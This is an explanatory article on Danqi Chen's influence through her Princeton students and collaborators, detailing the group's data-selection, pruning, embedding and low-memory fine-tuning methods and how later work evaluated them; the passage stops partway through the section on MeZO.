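# Danqi Chen's influence through her Princeton students and collaborators

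## The people in Chen's group and what counts as her influence

Danqi Chen is a computer scientist and associate professor at Princeton University who works on language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. She co-leads the Princeton NLP (natural language processing) Group and is an associate director of Princeton Language and Intelligence (PLI), the university's initiative on large AI models. She studied at Tsinghua University and earned her doctorate at Stanford in 2018 under Christopher Manning. She has also worked as a research scientist at Facebook AI Research and Google DeepMind, and spent the 2025–26 academic year on the technical staff of Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company.

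Chen's group is known for methods, models and datasets that people can use without a large company's budget. LESS, QuRating and WebOrganizer help choose or sort training data. Sheared LLaMA is a small model cut down from a larger one, MeZO reduces the memory needed to adapt a model, and ProLong and HELMET deal with long documents. SimPO trains a model on people's preferences between answers. Several of these projects include authors from other groups, so tracing her influence requires working out who contributed what.

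A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and researchers also count training data in tokens. Pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, teaches a model to predict the next token of a very large body of text. In the later stages, called post-training, the model learns to follow instructions and give the responses people prefer. Both pre-training and post-training normally use gradients. A gradient shows, for each of the model's weights, how a small change in that weight would change the error on given data, and training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the error. An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download and train further. A recipe is a published account of data, settings and steps, complete enough for others to repeat the training.

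### Chen's case for training models in universities

In the abstract of *Training Language Models in Academia*, a talk at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), Chen concedes that industry leads the training of large models almost entirely and that academics lack the computing power, infrastructure and proprietary data. She still thinks academics should take part, because engaging with the training process deepens their understanding of models and can lead to efficient methods that complement the large-scale work. She names three areas where they can contribute: small but capable models, understanding and improving training data, and post-training of open-weight models.

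She had made much the same argument in a December 2024 lecture at Columbia University, which Lobjanidze (2024) reported for the engineering school in *Training Language Models*. She started with a more modest job for academics: building benchmarks and finding out what the big models can and cannot do. That works even for models that outsiders can reach only through a company's paid interface. She then made the stronger claim that researchers can find better solutions "only if we can actually engage with the model training." For pre-training, she recommended studying models of two to three billion parameters and working out how to judge data quality, since most current approaches apply hand-written filter rules or look for text that resembles a trusted source such as Wikipedia. She said post-training is usually much more affordable.

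The "only if" is probably stronger than her argument requires, since a good benchmark can change what a whole field works on without its makers training anything. Her argument does depend on lessons learned on a model of two or three billion parameters carrying over to much larger ones, at least some of the time. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ by method. Her third area, post-training on open-weight models, is open to academics only as long as somebody with a large budget keeps releasing those models.

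An academic budget at Princeton is also not small. Princeton University's *AI at Princeton* (2024) puts its computing cluster at 300 Nvidia H100 GPUs, the specialised chips on which companies were then training large models. (Lobjanidze has "300 and 200 GPUs", perhaps a slip.) The cluster serves larger projects through PLI, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Research Photo* (2024). The university announced PLI in October 2023, and the money also pays for postdoctoral fellows, research scientists and engineers, according to Fuller-Wright's *Princeton Language and Intelligence initiative pushes the boundaries of large AI models* (2023). Chen told the Columbia audience that the cluster was "in no way comparable to the industry scale" but large enough to take a meaningful part in training.

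Some of the group's money comes from industry. On *Lab*, the web page that lists the group's members, Chen thanks the National Science Foundation and several private funders, along with Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies. Four of her six PhD graduates had company support: Mengzhou Xia from Apple and Bloomberg, Dan Friedman from Google, Tianyu Gao from IBM and Zexuan Zhong from JP Morgan.

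Chen's case is about access and understanding and has little to do with AI risk, though she is one of 25 authors on a position paper about that subject. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue that policymakers and researchers keep conflating two aims. They define safety as preventing harm that a system might do to the world around it, and security as protecting the system itself from malicious people. The methods differ too. A fault that occurs by accident once in a million uses may look tolerable in a safety estimate, but an attacker who knows how to trigger it can make it happen every time. The two aims can also conflict, since training a model to withstand attacks may lower its accuracy in ordinary use. Chen is not one of the paper's four corresponding authors, so it shows a view she was willing to sign but is weak evidence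 of her own priorities.

### Where the members of the group went

Chen's page lists six PhD graduates and nine former postdocs and visitors. The table gives their positions as listed on her page and adds Howard Yen, who is still a PhD student.

| Person | Role in the group | Present post |
|---|---|---|
| Zexuan Zhong | PhD 2024, *Language Models with Retrieval Augmentation and Conditional Computation* | Meta TBD (first job: x.ai) |
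| Tianyu Gao | PhD 2025, *Enabling Language Models to Process Information at Scale* | Meta TBD; incoming assistant professor, UC San Diego |
| Mengzhou Xia | PhD 2025, *Advancing the Pareto Frontier of Training Open Language Models* | OpenAI; incoming assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon |
| Howard Chen | PhD 2025, with Karthik Narasimhan, *Memory Adaptation in Language Models for Long-Horizon and Continual Tasks* | Engram |
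| Dan Friedman | PhD 2025, *Algorithmic Interpretability for Language Models* | Apple |
| Alexander Wettig | PhD 2026, *Building Better Language Models with Data Curation* | Cursor |
| Howard Yen | Undergraduate and master's student 2021–24, then PhD student | On leave at Anthropic |
| Jinhyuk Lee | Visiting postdoc 2020–21 | Google |
| Alexis Chevalier | Visiting postdoc, then PLI postdoc, 2022–24 | Cohere |
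| Yu Meng | Visiting PhD student 2023 | Assistant professor, University of Virginia |
| Tanya Goyal | PLI postdoc 2023–24 | Assistant professor, Cornell |
| Yong Lin | PLI postdoc 2024–25 | Meta TBD (first job: Thinking Machines Lab) |
| Catherine Chen | Postdoctoral fellow 2024–25 | Abridge |
| Xi Ye | PLI postdoc 2024–26 | Assistant professor, University of Alberta |
| Xinyi Wang | PLI postdoc 2025–26 | Luma AI |
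| Xingyu Fu | PLI postdoc 2025–26 | Meta |

The theses cover more than the three areas in Chen's talk. Wettig's thesis on data curation and Xia's on open models fall squarely within those areas. But Zhong worked partly on retrieval, which lets a model look things up in a store of documents while it answers, and Friedman worked on interpretability, the attempt to find out what computation a trained model carries out. Describing the group only in terms of low-cost training would leave out a fair part of its students' work.

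All six graduates now work at companies, though Gao and Xia have professorships waiting. Of the nine postdocs and visitors, Goyal, Meng and Ye are professors and the other six are in industry. Four people on the list are at Meta, including Lin, who went from Princeton to Thinking Machines Lab, where Chen also spent a year, and then to Meta. These jobs are decent evidence that companies building large models value the training people get in the group, but they don't show whether those people brought the group's methods with them.

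### Undergraduates and SimCSE

Undergraduates and short-term visitors did some of the group's best-known work. Zhiyuan Zeng, who visited as an undergraduate in the summer of 2023, co-wrote Sheared LLaMA. Aatmik Gupta and Saumya Malik, both Princeton undergraduates, wrote QuRating with Wettig and Chen. Zeng and Malik have since gone to the University of Washington for doctorates, and Gupta to the investment firm Bridgewater. Yen also began as an undergraduate and stayed on.

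The earliest and clearest case is Xingcheng Yao, a Tsinghua undergraduate who joined the group as a remote visitor in the spring of 2021. He became joint first author, with Gao, of *SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021).

SimCSE turns a sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers, and gives sentences with similar meanings similar embeddings. It runs each sentence through a pre-trained model twice with dropout, a standard training technique that sets a random tenth of the model's internal values to zero, so the two embeddings differ slightly. Training then moves those two embeddings closer together and away from the embeddings of the other sentences in the same batch.

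For a batch of N sentences, the error on sentence i is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_i,\,h_i')/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_i,\,h_j')/\tau}}$$

where h and h′ are the embeddings from the first and second run, sim is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the formula separates near matches from far ones. The error is small when a sentence's own second embedding is much closer to it than anyone else's.

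It is a little surprising that this works, since the model never sees two different sentences that mean the same thing. Gao and colleagues checked that dropout was responsible. On a standard set of sentence pairs, the method scored 82.5, where 100 would mean perfect agreement with the human ranking of how similar the pairs are. With dropout off, the score fell to 71.1. When they left dropout on but blanked out the same values both times, so that the two embeddings were identical, it fell to 43.6. More elaborate ways of varying the sentence did not help. Deleting a single word, for example, lowered the score to 75.9.

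Across seven such tests, the method averaged 76.25, against 72.05 for the best earlier method that used no labelled data. This first version started from BERT, a free model from Google, and was trained on a million sentences from Wikipedia. A second version, which averaged 81.57, learned from sentence pairs that people had labelled. It treated two sentences as a match if one followed from the other, and as a near miss to push apart if one contradicted the other.

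SimCSE's code and trained models were public from the start, and other researchers built on them. *English Contrastive Learning Can Learn Universal Cross-lingual Sentence Embeddings* (2022) applied the method to matching sentences across languages. *reCSE* (2024) still used SimCSE as its basic framework more than three years after the release. Two papers are a small sample, but they show how most of the group's work has spread. Other researchers download it, change a part and publish the result, whether or not Chen knows them.

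### Advising, co-advising, co-authorship and reuse

That last route is one of four ways Chen can be said to have influence. A single paper can involve all four, but they deserve different amounts of credit. In advising, she supervises the person who does the work, usually for years, and helps shape both the choice of problem and the paper. Co-advising divides that role. Howard Chen wrote his thesis under her and Karthik Narasimhan, another Princeton professor, and the current student Lucy He works with her and Peter Henderson. Co-authorship means only that her name is on the paper, and her share of the author list ranges from one in three on SimCSE to one in 25 on the position paper on risk. Reuse happens after release, when people take up the code, the data or the idea.

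Teaching and conference work fall outside these categories, and their effects are harder to trace. Under *Teaching & Service*, Chen lists a graduate course on understanding large language models from autumn 2022. She was also a program chair of the first Conference on Language Modeling in 2024.

Sadhika Malladi is not on Chen's list of students, though a reader going by author lists might take her for one because the two have written several papers together. Malladi writes that she did her doctorate at Princeton on theoretical machine learning with Sanjeev Arora, a professor in the same department. She then took a postdoctoral post at Microsoft Research in New York and is due to start as an assistant professor at UC San Diego in autumn 2026.

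Arora's involvement with Chen's group goes beyond that one student. He and Chen have taught three courses together, most recently a graduate course on large language models in autumn 2024, and their students also work together. LESS is by Xia, Malladi, Suchin Gururangan, Arora and Chen, according to *Sadhika Malladi*, a page in the dblp computer science bibliography. Chen was Xia's adviser and Malladi's co-author. Malladi, Arora and Chen also worked together on MeZO. *Papers*, a Princeton publication list, includes two more papers that Malladi and Chen co-wrote. One, on adding information about a document's source during pre-training, has Gao as first author. The other, on a side effect of preference training, has Arora as a co-author. Crediting all of this to Chen's group would count Arora's work as hers.

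Yu Meng came to Princeton in 2023 as a visiting PhD student, not a postdoc, though Chen's page lists both under one heading. According to the University of Virginia's *Yu Meng* page, he received his PhD that year from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, where he worked with Jiawei Han, and was to join Virginia in January 2024. Meng, Xia and Chen published SimPO later in 2024. Chen has a good claim to some of the credit for SimPO, as co-author and as Xia's adviser. She has much less claim to credit for Meng's career, since Han trained him as a doctoral student and he had written several papers on training language models before the visit.

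SWE-bench is the hardest of these cases because the work is so well known and Chen is so close to it. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* to test whether language models could do real software work. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 2,294 that developers had accepted, that fixed a reported problem and that came with at least one test that failed before the fix and passed after it. Each became a task in which a model gets the problem report and the program's code and has to write a fix that passes the project's own tests. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. OpenAI later worked with the SWE-bench team on SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version that, according to *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024), dealt with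 vague problem descriptions and overly specific tests.

Wettig is the third of the paper's seven authors, and Chen is not among them. Narasimhan is last, the position that usually goes to the senior researcher in this field. In the acknowledgements, Jimenez and colleagues thank Chen for feedback and advice, along with six people from her list: Zhong, Gao, Xia, Friedman, Gupta and Adithya Bhaskar, a current PhD student. Most of the authors also give PLI, which Chen helps to direct, as an affiliation.

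An adviser seems to deserve a small share of the credit for running a group in which a student is free to spend months on another professor's project, and for reading the draft. But Wettig worked on SWE-bench without Chen, and its authors deserve the credit for the benchmark's wide use. SWE-bench also makes it harder to attribute Wettig's career to her advising. His thesis under Chen was about choosing training data, but his job at Cursor is to train coding agents, which is at least as close to his work on SWE-bench as to his thesis.

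## Methods for choosing training data

Data selection means choosing which documents or examples from a larger pool a model will learn from. Training data was one of the three areas Chen recommended to academics, and her group has produced three methods for choosing it. LESS, with Mengzhou Xia and Sadhika Malladi as joint first authors, picks examples for instruction tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from pairs of requests and good responses. QuRating and WebOrganizer, both led by Alexander Wettig, deal with pre-training text. All three methods take computing power that a lab could instead use to train its model for longer, so it isn't enough to show that chosen data beats random data.

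### How LESS picks examples

Suppose a lab has a large, mixed collection of instruction data and wants a model that is good at one thing, but has only a few examples of that task. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, rank the whole collection by how much each example should help. They start from a standard approximation. If a model takes one training step on an example z, its error on a target example z′ changes by about

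$$-\eta\,\nabla \ell(z')\cdot\nabla \ell(z)$$

where ℓ is the error, ∇ℓ its gradient and η the size of the step. When the two gradients point in similar directions, the dot product is positive and the step should lower the error on z′.

LESS first trains a model briefly on a random 5% of the pool, making four passes and saving a copy of the model after each. Training on data chosen after this warmup gave an average score of 49.3 on three tests. Data chosen using gradients from the untouched model gave 46.2, hardly better than random data at 46.0.

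LESS next computes a gradient for every example in the pool at each of the four saved copies. Full gradients are too large to store for each example, so LESS uses LoRA, a technique that freezes the model and trains small add-on matrices. This cuts the gradient to less than 2% of the model's size. LESS then multiplies the gradient by a random matrix of +1s and −1s to reduce it to 8,192 numbers. This roughly preserves dot products, so the compressed gradients can still be compared. For the pool examples, LESS also adjusts the gradient to match the step that Adam, the usual training algorithm, would take.

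LESS then compares each candidate with the target examples by cosine similarity instead of the dot product. For a target gradient of (1, 0), the candidate (3, 4) has a dot product of 3 and the candidate (0.8, 0.6) has a dot product of 0.8, so (3, 4) ranks first, but only because it is longer. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, which gives 0.6 for (3, 4) and 0.8 for (0.8, 0.6) and reverses the order. In instruction data, long gradients tend to come from short responses, because a response's gradient is an average over its tokens. Ranking by dot product therefore favoured short examples and gave markedly worse models.

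LESS adds up the similarities over the four saved copies, keeps the top 5% of the pool and trains the final model on that.

The pool in the experiments held about 270,000 examples. The three tests were MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), TyDiQA (questions about a passage, in nine languages) and BBH (hard reasoning problems). Xia and colleagues summarise the gain over random selection as 2 to 5 points, but their detailed results vary more. In the nine cases where the same model was used to select the data and then trained on it, the gains ran from 0.6 to 3.7 points, and four were below 2. Perhaps more strikingly, training on the selected 5% also beat training on the whole pool in five of those cases.

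Data selected with Llama-2-7B also helped other models. The larger Llama-2-13B and the unrelated Mistral-7B scored 0.6 to 4.8 points higher with it than with random data. On TyDiQA, Llama-2-13B scored higher with the smaller model's selection (57.5) than with its own (54.6), which suggests that the ranking is less precise than the formula implies.

In one example, the target was a question in Bengali, and LESS used gradients to choose an English example of the same kind of task, answering a question from a passage. Two methods that need less computation chose Bengali text from unrelated tasks, such as detecting hate speech.

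### Whether LESS is worth its cost

Computing the gradients for the pool took 48 hours on one A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip. Xia and colleagues acknowledged that other methods need less computation, but argued that the extra computation could still be worthwhile because a lab can reuse the stored gradients for new target tasks and use a small model to choose data for a large one.

Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, tested both. They note that computing the gradient for an example takes about as much compute as training on it. Scoring the whole pool therefore takes at least as much compute as training on it once, if the same model is used for scoring and training. They trained more than 600 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and compared LESS with random selection, word matching, a small embedding model and perplexity (how poorly a model predicts the text).

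With the amount of training data held fixed, LESS consistently performed best. With total computing power held fixed, word matching and embeddings beat it for models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. LESS beat them only when a 7-billion-parameter model selected data for a 70-billion-parameter one, and Yin and Rush estimate that the trained model has to be about ten times the size of the selecting model. Reusing the gradients also helped, but LESS needed about 20 target tasks to beat the best of the methods that use less computing power. Both of the original defences are therefore valid, though at a scale few university groups work at. Xia helped to set up the code for this study, so misuse of the method is unlikely to explain the result.

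In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000 for each of seven tasks. LESS averaged 44.2, compared with 40.9 and 42.2 for two kinds of random selection, but a method called RDS+ averaged 46.4 with less compute. RDS+ compares examples using the model's internal values as it processes them, so it needs no gradients. When the researchers enlarged the pool to 5.8 million examples, the RDS+ average rose to 50.5. LESS required too much compute for them to run it on the larger pool.

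In the LESS paper, a method of the same family as RDS+ did worse than random choice on all three tests. Xia and colleagues' version used the internal values at the last token only, while RDS+ takes a weighted average over all the tokens. About four-fifths of the gap between the average scores of LESS and RDS+ comes from one task, writing code, where LESS scored 19.6 and RDS+ 31.8. LESS was the best of all the methods on TyDiQA, one of its original tests. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) reports a newer method of the same kind that beat RDS+ by about 1.4 and 1.5 points in its main comparison.

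Part of the disagreement comes from comparing whole methods, each of which combines a way of describing examples with a rule for picking among them. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested the two parts separately. They sorted a pool of candidates into ten bands by distance from the target examples, trained a model on 500 examples from each band and measured its error on the target. The error rose reliably with distance only when LESS's gradients were used to describe the examples. The original picking rule, which keeps the candidates with the highest similarity to any one target example, did poorly. A better rule for small training sets was to go through the target examples in turn, picking the nearest remaining candidate to each.

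With that second rule, LESS's gradients gave the best scores on three of five tasks for Llama-2-7B. The advantage shrank as the training sets grew, and random selection often did as well. When Nayak and colleagues switched to a newer pool, RDS+ and an ordinary sentence embedding matched or beat LESS. It seems that the gradients carry information about what training will do, but that a lab with one small model and one task would usually be better off with a method that needs less compute.

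The amount of computation required may be falling, though. *LESSER* (Zhang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) follows the LESS procedure but takes gradients only for the model's output layer. A program can compute these by running the text through the model once, without working backwards through all the layers. This cut the computation for the gradient step by a factor of 9.7. That step had accounted for at least 97% of the computation in the team's runs of LESS. Across four models and five tasks, the scores differed from those of LESS by an average of 1.3 points, in either direction. The same substitution also worked in GradAlign, a method that uses gradients to choose problems for reinforcement learning.

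### QuRating

LESS needs a target task, but pre-training usually doesn't have one, so a lab has to decide what counts as good text in general. *QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to judge this, instead of the filter rules and trusted sources that Chen criticised in her Columbia lecture. GPT-3.5 was asked about four qualities, which were writing style, facts and trivia, educational value and the expertise a reader needs. For each quality, it compared 250,000 pairs of texts and chose the text that had more of it.

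The researchers had the model compare texts in pairs because it was better at comparing them than at grading them. In a trial on ten documents, its pairwise judgments agreed with the researchers' ranking at 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, while its grades from 1 to 10 agreed at 0.61.

To turn comparisons into scores, QuRating uses the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical formula for ranking from pairwise contests:

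$$P(B \text{ beats } A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_B - s_A)}}$$

Wettig and colleagues trained a small model, a version of the group's Sheared LLaMA, to give texts scores that fit GPT-3.5's judgments between pairs of texts. If two texts have equal scores, each should win half the time. A text that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher should win 88% of the time. They then used the model to score a collection of 260 billion tokens.

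The obvious next step is to keep the best-scoring text and throw the rest away. QuRating samples instead, with a chance proportional to

$$e^{s/\tau}$$

where τ, the temperature, sets how picky the sampling is. Take two documents whose scores are two points apart. At a temperature of 2, the better one is 2.7 times as likely to come up on a given draw. At 1 it is 7.4 times as likely, and at 0.5 about 55 times. Near zero the method takes only the top of the list, and at very high temperatures it ignores the scores.

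In the experiments, models with 1.3 billion parameters were trained on 30 billion tokens each and tested on ten tasks. The model trained on random text averaged 44.9. Sampling text for educational value at a temperature of 2 raised the average to 46.7 and improved results on all ten tasks. This helped about as much as training on 50% more random text, which gave an average of 46.8. Choosing text that resembled Wikipedia, the approach Chen had criticised, gave an average of 42.9, which was worse than random text.

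Training on only the text rated most educational also gave an average score of 46.7, with a large improvement in reading comprehension and a small loss in world knowledge. Taking only the texts rated highest for expertise did much more damage, lowering the commonsense score from 55.0 to 48.7. Selecting by writing style made almost no difference, though style might seem the most natural meaning of quality.

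Scoring the collection took the equivalent of 520 hours on an H100 chip, while training one of these models took about 200. Training for 50% longer would have added only about 100 hours, so for a single model of this size, it would have reached the same result with less compute. The method saves compute only if people reuse the scores or train a much larger model. Wettig and colleagues released the scored collection, but they say it is uncertain whether the results transfer to larger models.

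They also looked at whose writing the scores favour by sampling 10% of a set of web pages in which people describe themselves. Sampling for expertise kept 21% of the pages by research associates and 6% of those by people who called themselves "mommy" or "quilter".

Later researchers have objected to fixing the scores in advance. *OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a project that included researchers from Alibaba's Qwen team, classes QuRating as a static filter, meaning that it scores a document once and ignores what the model has learned since. OPUS scores text during training and beat random selection by an average of 2.2 points over ten benchmarks. Its method stays close to the Princeton work. It compares the steps that the training algorithm would actually take, as LESS does, and samples by an exponential formula to keep the data varied, as QuRating does. OPUS also gave further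 gains on text that static filters had already cleaned, so the two approaches can be combined.

### WebOrganizer

Scoring pages individually does not show what the collection as a whole contains. WebOrganizer sorts pages into 24 topics, such as health or politics, and separately into 24 formats, such as tutorials or news articles. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) wrote the category definitions by hand and revised them after seeing how a large Llama model applied them. They then trained classifiers with only 140 million parameters to reproduce its labels, because running the large model over the web would have cost far too much.

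To decide how much of each category to use, the group trained 512 tiny models, each on a different mixture of topics, and fitted a statistical model that predicts performance from the mixture. They then searched for the mixture with the best predicted performance, and did the same for formats. They combined the two mixtures by multiplying their proportions. For example, if the topic mixture was 20% science and the format mixture was 10% tutorials, science tutorials would make up 2% of the data.

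They optimized the mixtures for two tests, MMLU and the commonsense test HellaSwag, and trained one-billion-parameter models. The table shows average accuracy over nine tests, in percent. FineWeb-Edu and DCLM are quality filters from other groups. FineWeb-Edu, like the best of QuRating's scores, rates text for educational value.

| Starting data | Original mixture | Topics and formats reweighted |
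|---|---|---|
| Cleaned web text | 51.6 | 54.6 |
| Text chosen by the FineWeb-Edu filter | 54.2 | 56.2 |
| Text chosen by the DCLM filter | 55.1 | 56.1 |

Reweighting alone slightly beat the FineWeb-Edu filter alone. Wettig and colleagues measured the mix of topics and formats the filter selects, then drew random pages in the same proportions. This recovered 84% of the filter's gain, so on these tests FineWeb-Edu helps mostly by changing that mix. The same method recovered only 35% of the DCLM filter's gain, which suggests that the DCLM filter does more to separate good pages from bad ones within a category.

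The data suited to the two target tests also differed considerably, with much more science and technology for MMLU and more pages on home and hobbies for HellaSwag. "Quality" in this line of research partly means how well the data suits the tests the researchers picked.

### Olmo 3 and other users

The largest use of WebOrganizer is in Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the team sorted 9.7 billion web documents into WebOrganizer's 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 tiers by quality score. The team could then adjust how much of each of the 480 subsets to use. They left out WebOrganizer's formats and replaced its classifiers with a simpler and faster one.

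The Olmo 3 report reasonably calls WebOrganizer "our" tool, since everyone on the WebOrganizer paper except Chen, including Wettig, lists Ai2 as an affiliation. Because Ai2 was a collaborator, its use of the method shows that it works in a training run of nearly six trillion tokens, but not that outsiders found it worth adopting. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) separately adopts the quality tiers, using twenty as Olmo 3 does, but that part of the design is Ai2's.

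Danqi Chen's whole case depends on whether lessons from small models hold for bigger ones, and follow-up research at Ai2 bears on this question. *Olmix* (Mayee Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026), in which Danqi Chen was not involved, describes the mixing method behind Olmo 3. The researchers used WebOrganizer's topics to check whether mixtures rank in the same order when tested on tiny models as on models with one billion parameters. The rankings agreed closely when the tiny models had at least 15 million parameters, with a correlation above 0.89, but the correlation fell to 0.73 at one million. WebOrganizer's own test models had 50 million, so they were probably big enough for the billion-parameter models in that paper. The comparison doesn't extend to models the size of Olmo 3's larger one, which has 32 billion parameters.

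Some adopters of WebOrganizer have no tie to Ai2. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a dataset of 24 trillion tokens, copies WebOrganizer's formats as one of its ways of labelling documents. *DoTA-RAG* (2025), a system that looks up documents to answer questions, uses the topics to decide which parts of its store to search. *LinMix* (2026) tests a new way of choosing mixtures on the 200-billion-token WebOrganizer collection. These projects mostly use WebOrganizer for its labels, so their adoption is not evidence that the reweighting works.

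In the best outside test of the reweighting, it mostly did worse than random sampling. In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write and test its own rules for selecting data. (This is Yan Meng of the University of Amsterdam, not Yu Meng of SimPO.) For comparison, they reweighted WebOrganizer's 24 topics with RegMix, the method that Wettig's team had adapted. At all five model sizes, models trained on the reweighted text had a higher error on held-out text than models trained on a random sample. They also did slightly worse on a set of 22 other tasks at four of the five sizes.

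The test was hard because the pool was ClimbMix, which Nvidia had already grouped and reweighted, and the held-out text came from the same pool. At the largest size, even the agent's own rules failed to beat random choice on the held-out text. The result is therefore weak evidence about raw web text, where WebOrganizer made its gains, but it suggests that a lab starting from a well-prepared collection shouldn't expect the same gains. One of the agent's two best rules still used the topic and format labels to stop common kinds of page from crowding out the rest. Both rules also chose between a third and a half of the training set at random, which fits QuRating's finding that taking only the top-rated text can backfire.

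## Cheaper small models, low-memory fine-tuning and long documents

Chen's students have also worked on reducing the cost of training, including in Sheared LLaMA and MeZO. MeZO deals with fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further on a particular task. ProLong and HELMET concern the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

### Sheared LLaMA

When work on *Sheared LLaMA* began, Meta's smallest LLaMA model had 7 billion parameters, and anyone who wanted an equally strong model of about 3 billion had to train it from scratch. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2023) instead started from Llama-2-7B and used structured pruning, which deletes whole components and leaves an ordinary model that is smaller and runs faster.

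Llama-2-7B is a stack of 32 layers. Each layer has 32 attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a block of 11,008 internal units. Between layers, the model represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers. Xia and colleagues attached a mask, a number between 0 and 1, to every layer, head, unit and position in that list. The mask multiplies the output of its part, so a mask of 0 removes the part and a mask of 1 leaves it alone. Training adjusts the masks along with the model's weights to keep the prediction error low, and adds a penalty whenever the surviving parts do not match the chosen shape. For the heads in one layer, the penalty is

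$$\lambda\left(\sum z - H\right) + \phi\left(\sum z - H\right)^2$$

where Σz is the sum of the masks and H is the number of heads wanted. If the target is 20 heads and the masks add up to 23, the penalty is 3λ + 9φ. Training pushes λ and φ up while the count is too high, so the extra heads become more and more expensive to keep.

For their 2.7-billion-parameter model, the researchers largely copied the shape of INCITE-Base-3B, an existing open model, because they assumed its builders had already found a good balance. That shape has the same number of attention heads in every layer. CoFiPruning, an earlier method by Xia, Zexuan Zhong and Chen, left different numbers in different layers. A 2.7-billion-parameter model made with CoFiPruning predicted text slightly better right after pruning, but generated 37 tokens a second, compared with 43 for the uniform model.

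Pruning took 0.4 billion tokens and did a lot of damage, which the group repaired with 50 billion tokens of further pre-training. The damage was uneven. With the usual mix of data, a pruned 1.3-billion-parameter model ended up better at predicting program code than the group's estimate for a Llama 2 model of that size trained from scratch. On C4, a large collection of web text, it was still well behind. The group therefore changed the mix during training. At regular intervals, their program measures the model's error on each kind of text and updates that kind's share w of the data:

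$$w_i' = \frac{w_i\,e^{\Delta_i}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{\Delta_j}}$$

Here Δ is the amount by which the current error exceeds the estimate, or zero if it doesn't. Suppose two kinds of text have equal shares and gaps of 0 and 0.2. The first keeps its weight of 0.5, while the second rises to 0.5 × 1.22 = 0.61. Dividing by their sum gives new shares of about 0.45 and 0.55. If the gaps stayed the same for five updates, the second share would reach 0.73. In the real run, C4 went from 15% of the data to 49%.

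The larger Sheared LLaMA model averaged 56.7 on 11 tests, against 55.7 for OpenLLaMA-3B-v2, which was trained from scratch on a trillion tokens. Llama-2-7B scored 64.6. The Sheared LLaMA model was weak at code, solving 4.9% of a set of programming problems on the first try, against 10.4% for OpenLLaMA-3B-v2 and 12.8% for Llama-2-7B. The changing data mix may have made this worse, since less than 1% of the further training data came from GitHub.

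Xia and colleagues estimate that their pruned model matched OpenLLaMA-3B-v2 with about 3% of the computation needed to train from scratch. This excludes the computation Meta used to train Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens. The exclusion is fair for a university that can download Llama 2, because Meta has already paid for that training, but it makes the estimate less informative about whether pruning saves computation overall. To address this, the researchers compare their 1.3-billion-parameter model with TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on 3 trillion tokens. Their model scored 51.0 to TinyLlama's 50.0 and needed fewer tokens, even counting those used for Llama 2. But training computation grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so training Llama-2-7B alone took about four times as much computation as training TinyLlama.

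The advantage also depends on which small models are already available, so the case for pruning weakens as companies release better ones. When the group trained both models further, INCITE-Base-3B started ahead of the pruned model but levelled off, and the pruned model passed it. The group concedes that it may not have chosen the best settings for INCITE, and that a strong enough small model could be a better starting point than a pruned one.

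Many people used the models. Xia counted more than 800,000 downloads in a year in her early 2025 talk, *Advancing the Pareto Frontier of Training Open Language Models*, though such counts include automated downloads. She also claimed an effect on industry practice, but her slide's text names no company. One documented user is the group itself, which used one for QuRating's scoring model.

### MeZO

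Training a model usually takes much more memory than running it. Ordinary training works backwards through the layers to compute the gradient, so the computer has to keep the intermediate results from every layer. It must also store the gradient and, with Adam, running averages of past gradients. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) reports that one 80-gigabyte A100 chip could run a model of 30 billion parameters but could fine-tune only one of 2.7 billion with ordinary training. The paper introduced MeZO, a method from the collaboration between Chen's group and Sanjeev Arora's that fine-tunes a model in about the memory needed to run it.

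MeZO never works backwards. It nudges all the weights θ at once by a small random amount, measures the error L, nudges them the opposite way and measures again. The estimated gradient is

$$\hat g = \frac{L(\theta + \epsilon z) - L(\theta - \epsilon z)}{2\epsilon}\, z$$

where z is a list of random numbers, one for each weight, and ε is the size of the nudge.

Suppose a model has two weights, an error of 3 and a true gradient of (1, 2). Let z be (0.5, −1) and ε be 0.001. Nudging the weights by εz changes the error to 2.9985, and nudging them by −εz changes it to 3.0015. The difference, −0.003, divided by 0.002 is −1.5, so the estimated gradient is −1.5 × (0.5, −1) = (−0.75, 1.5). The first number has the wrong sign, but a step of size 0.01 against this estimate still lowers the error from 3 to about 2.978. In general, the two nudges show which way is downhill along z, and a small enough step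 that way lowers the error. Over many random choices of z, the estimates average out to the true gradient.

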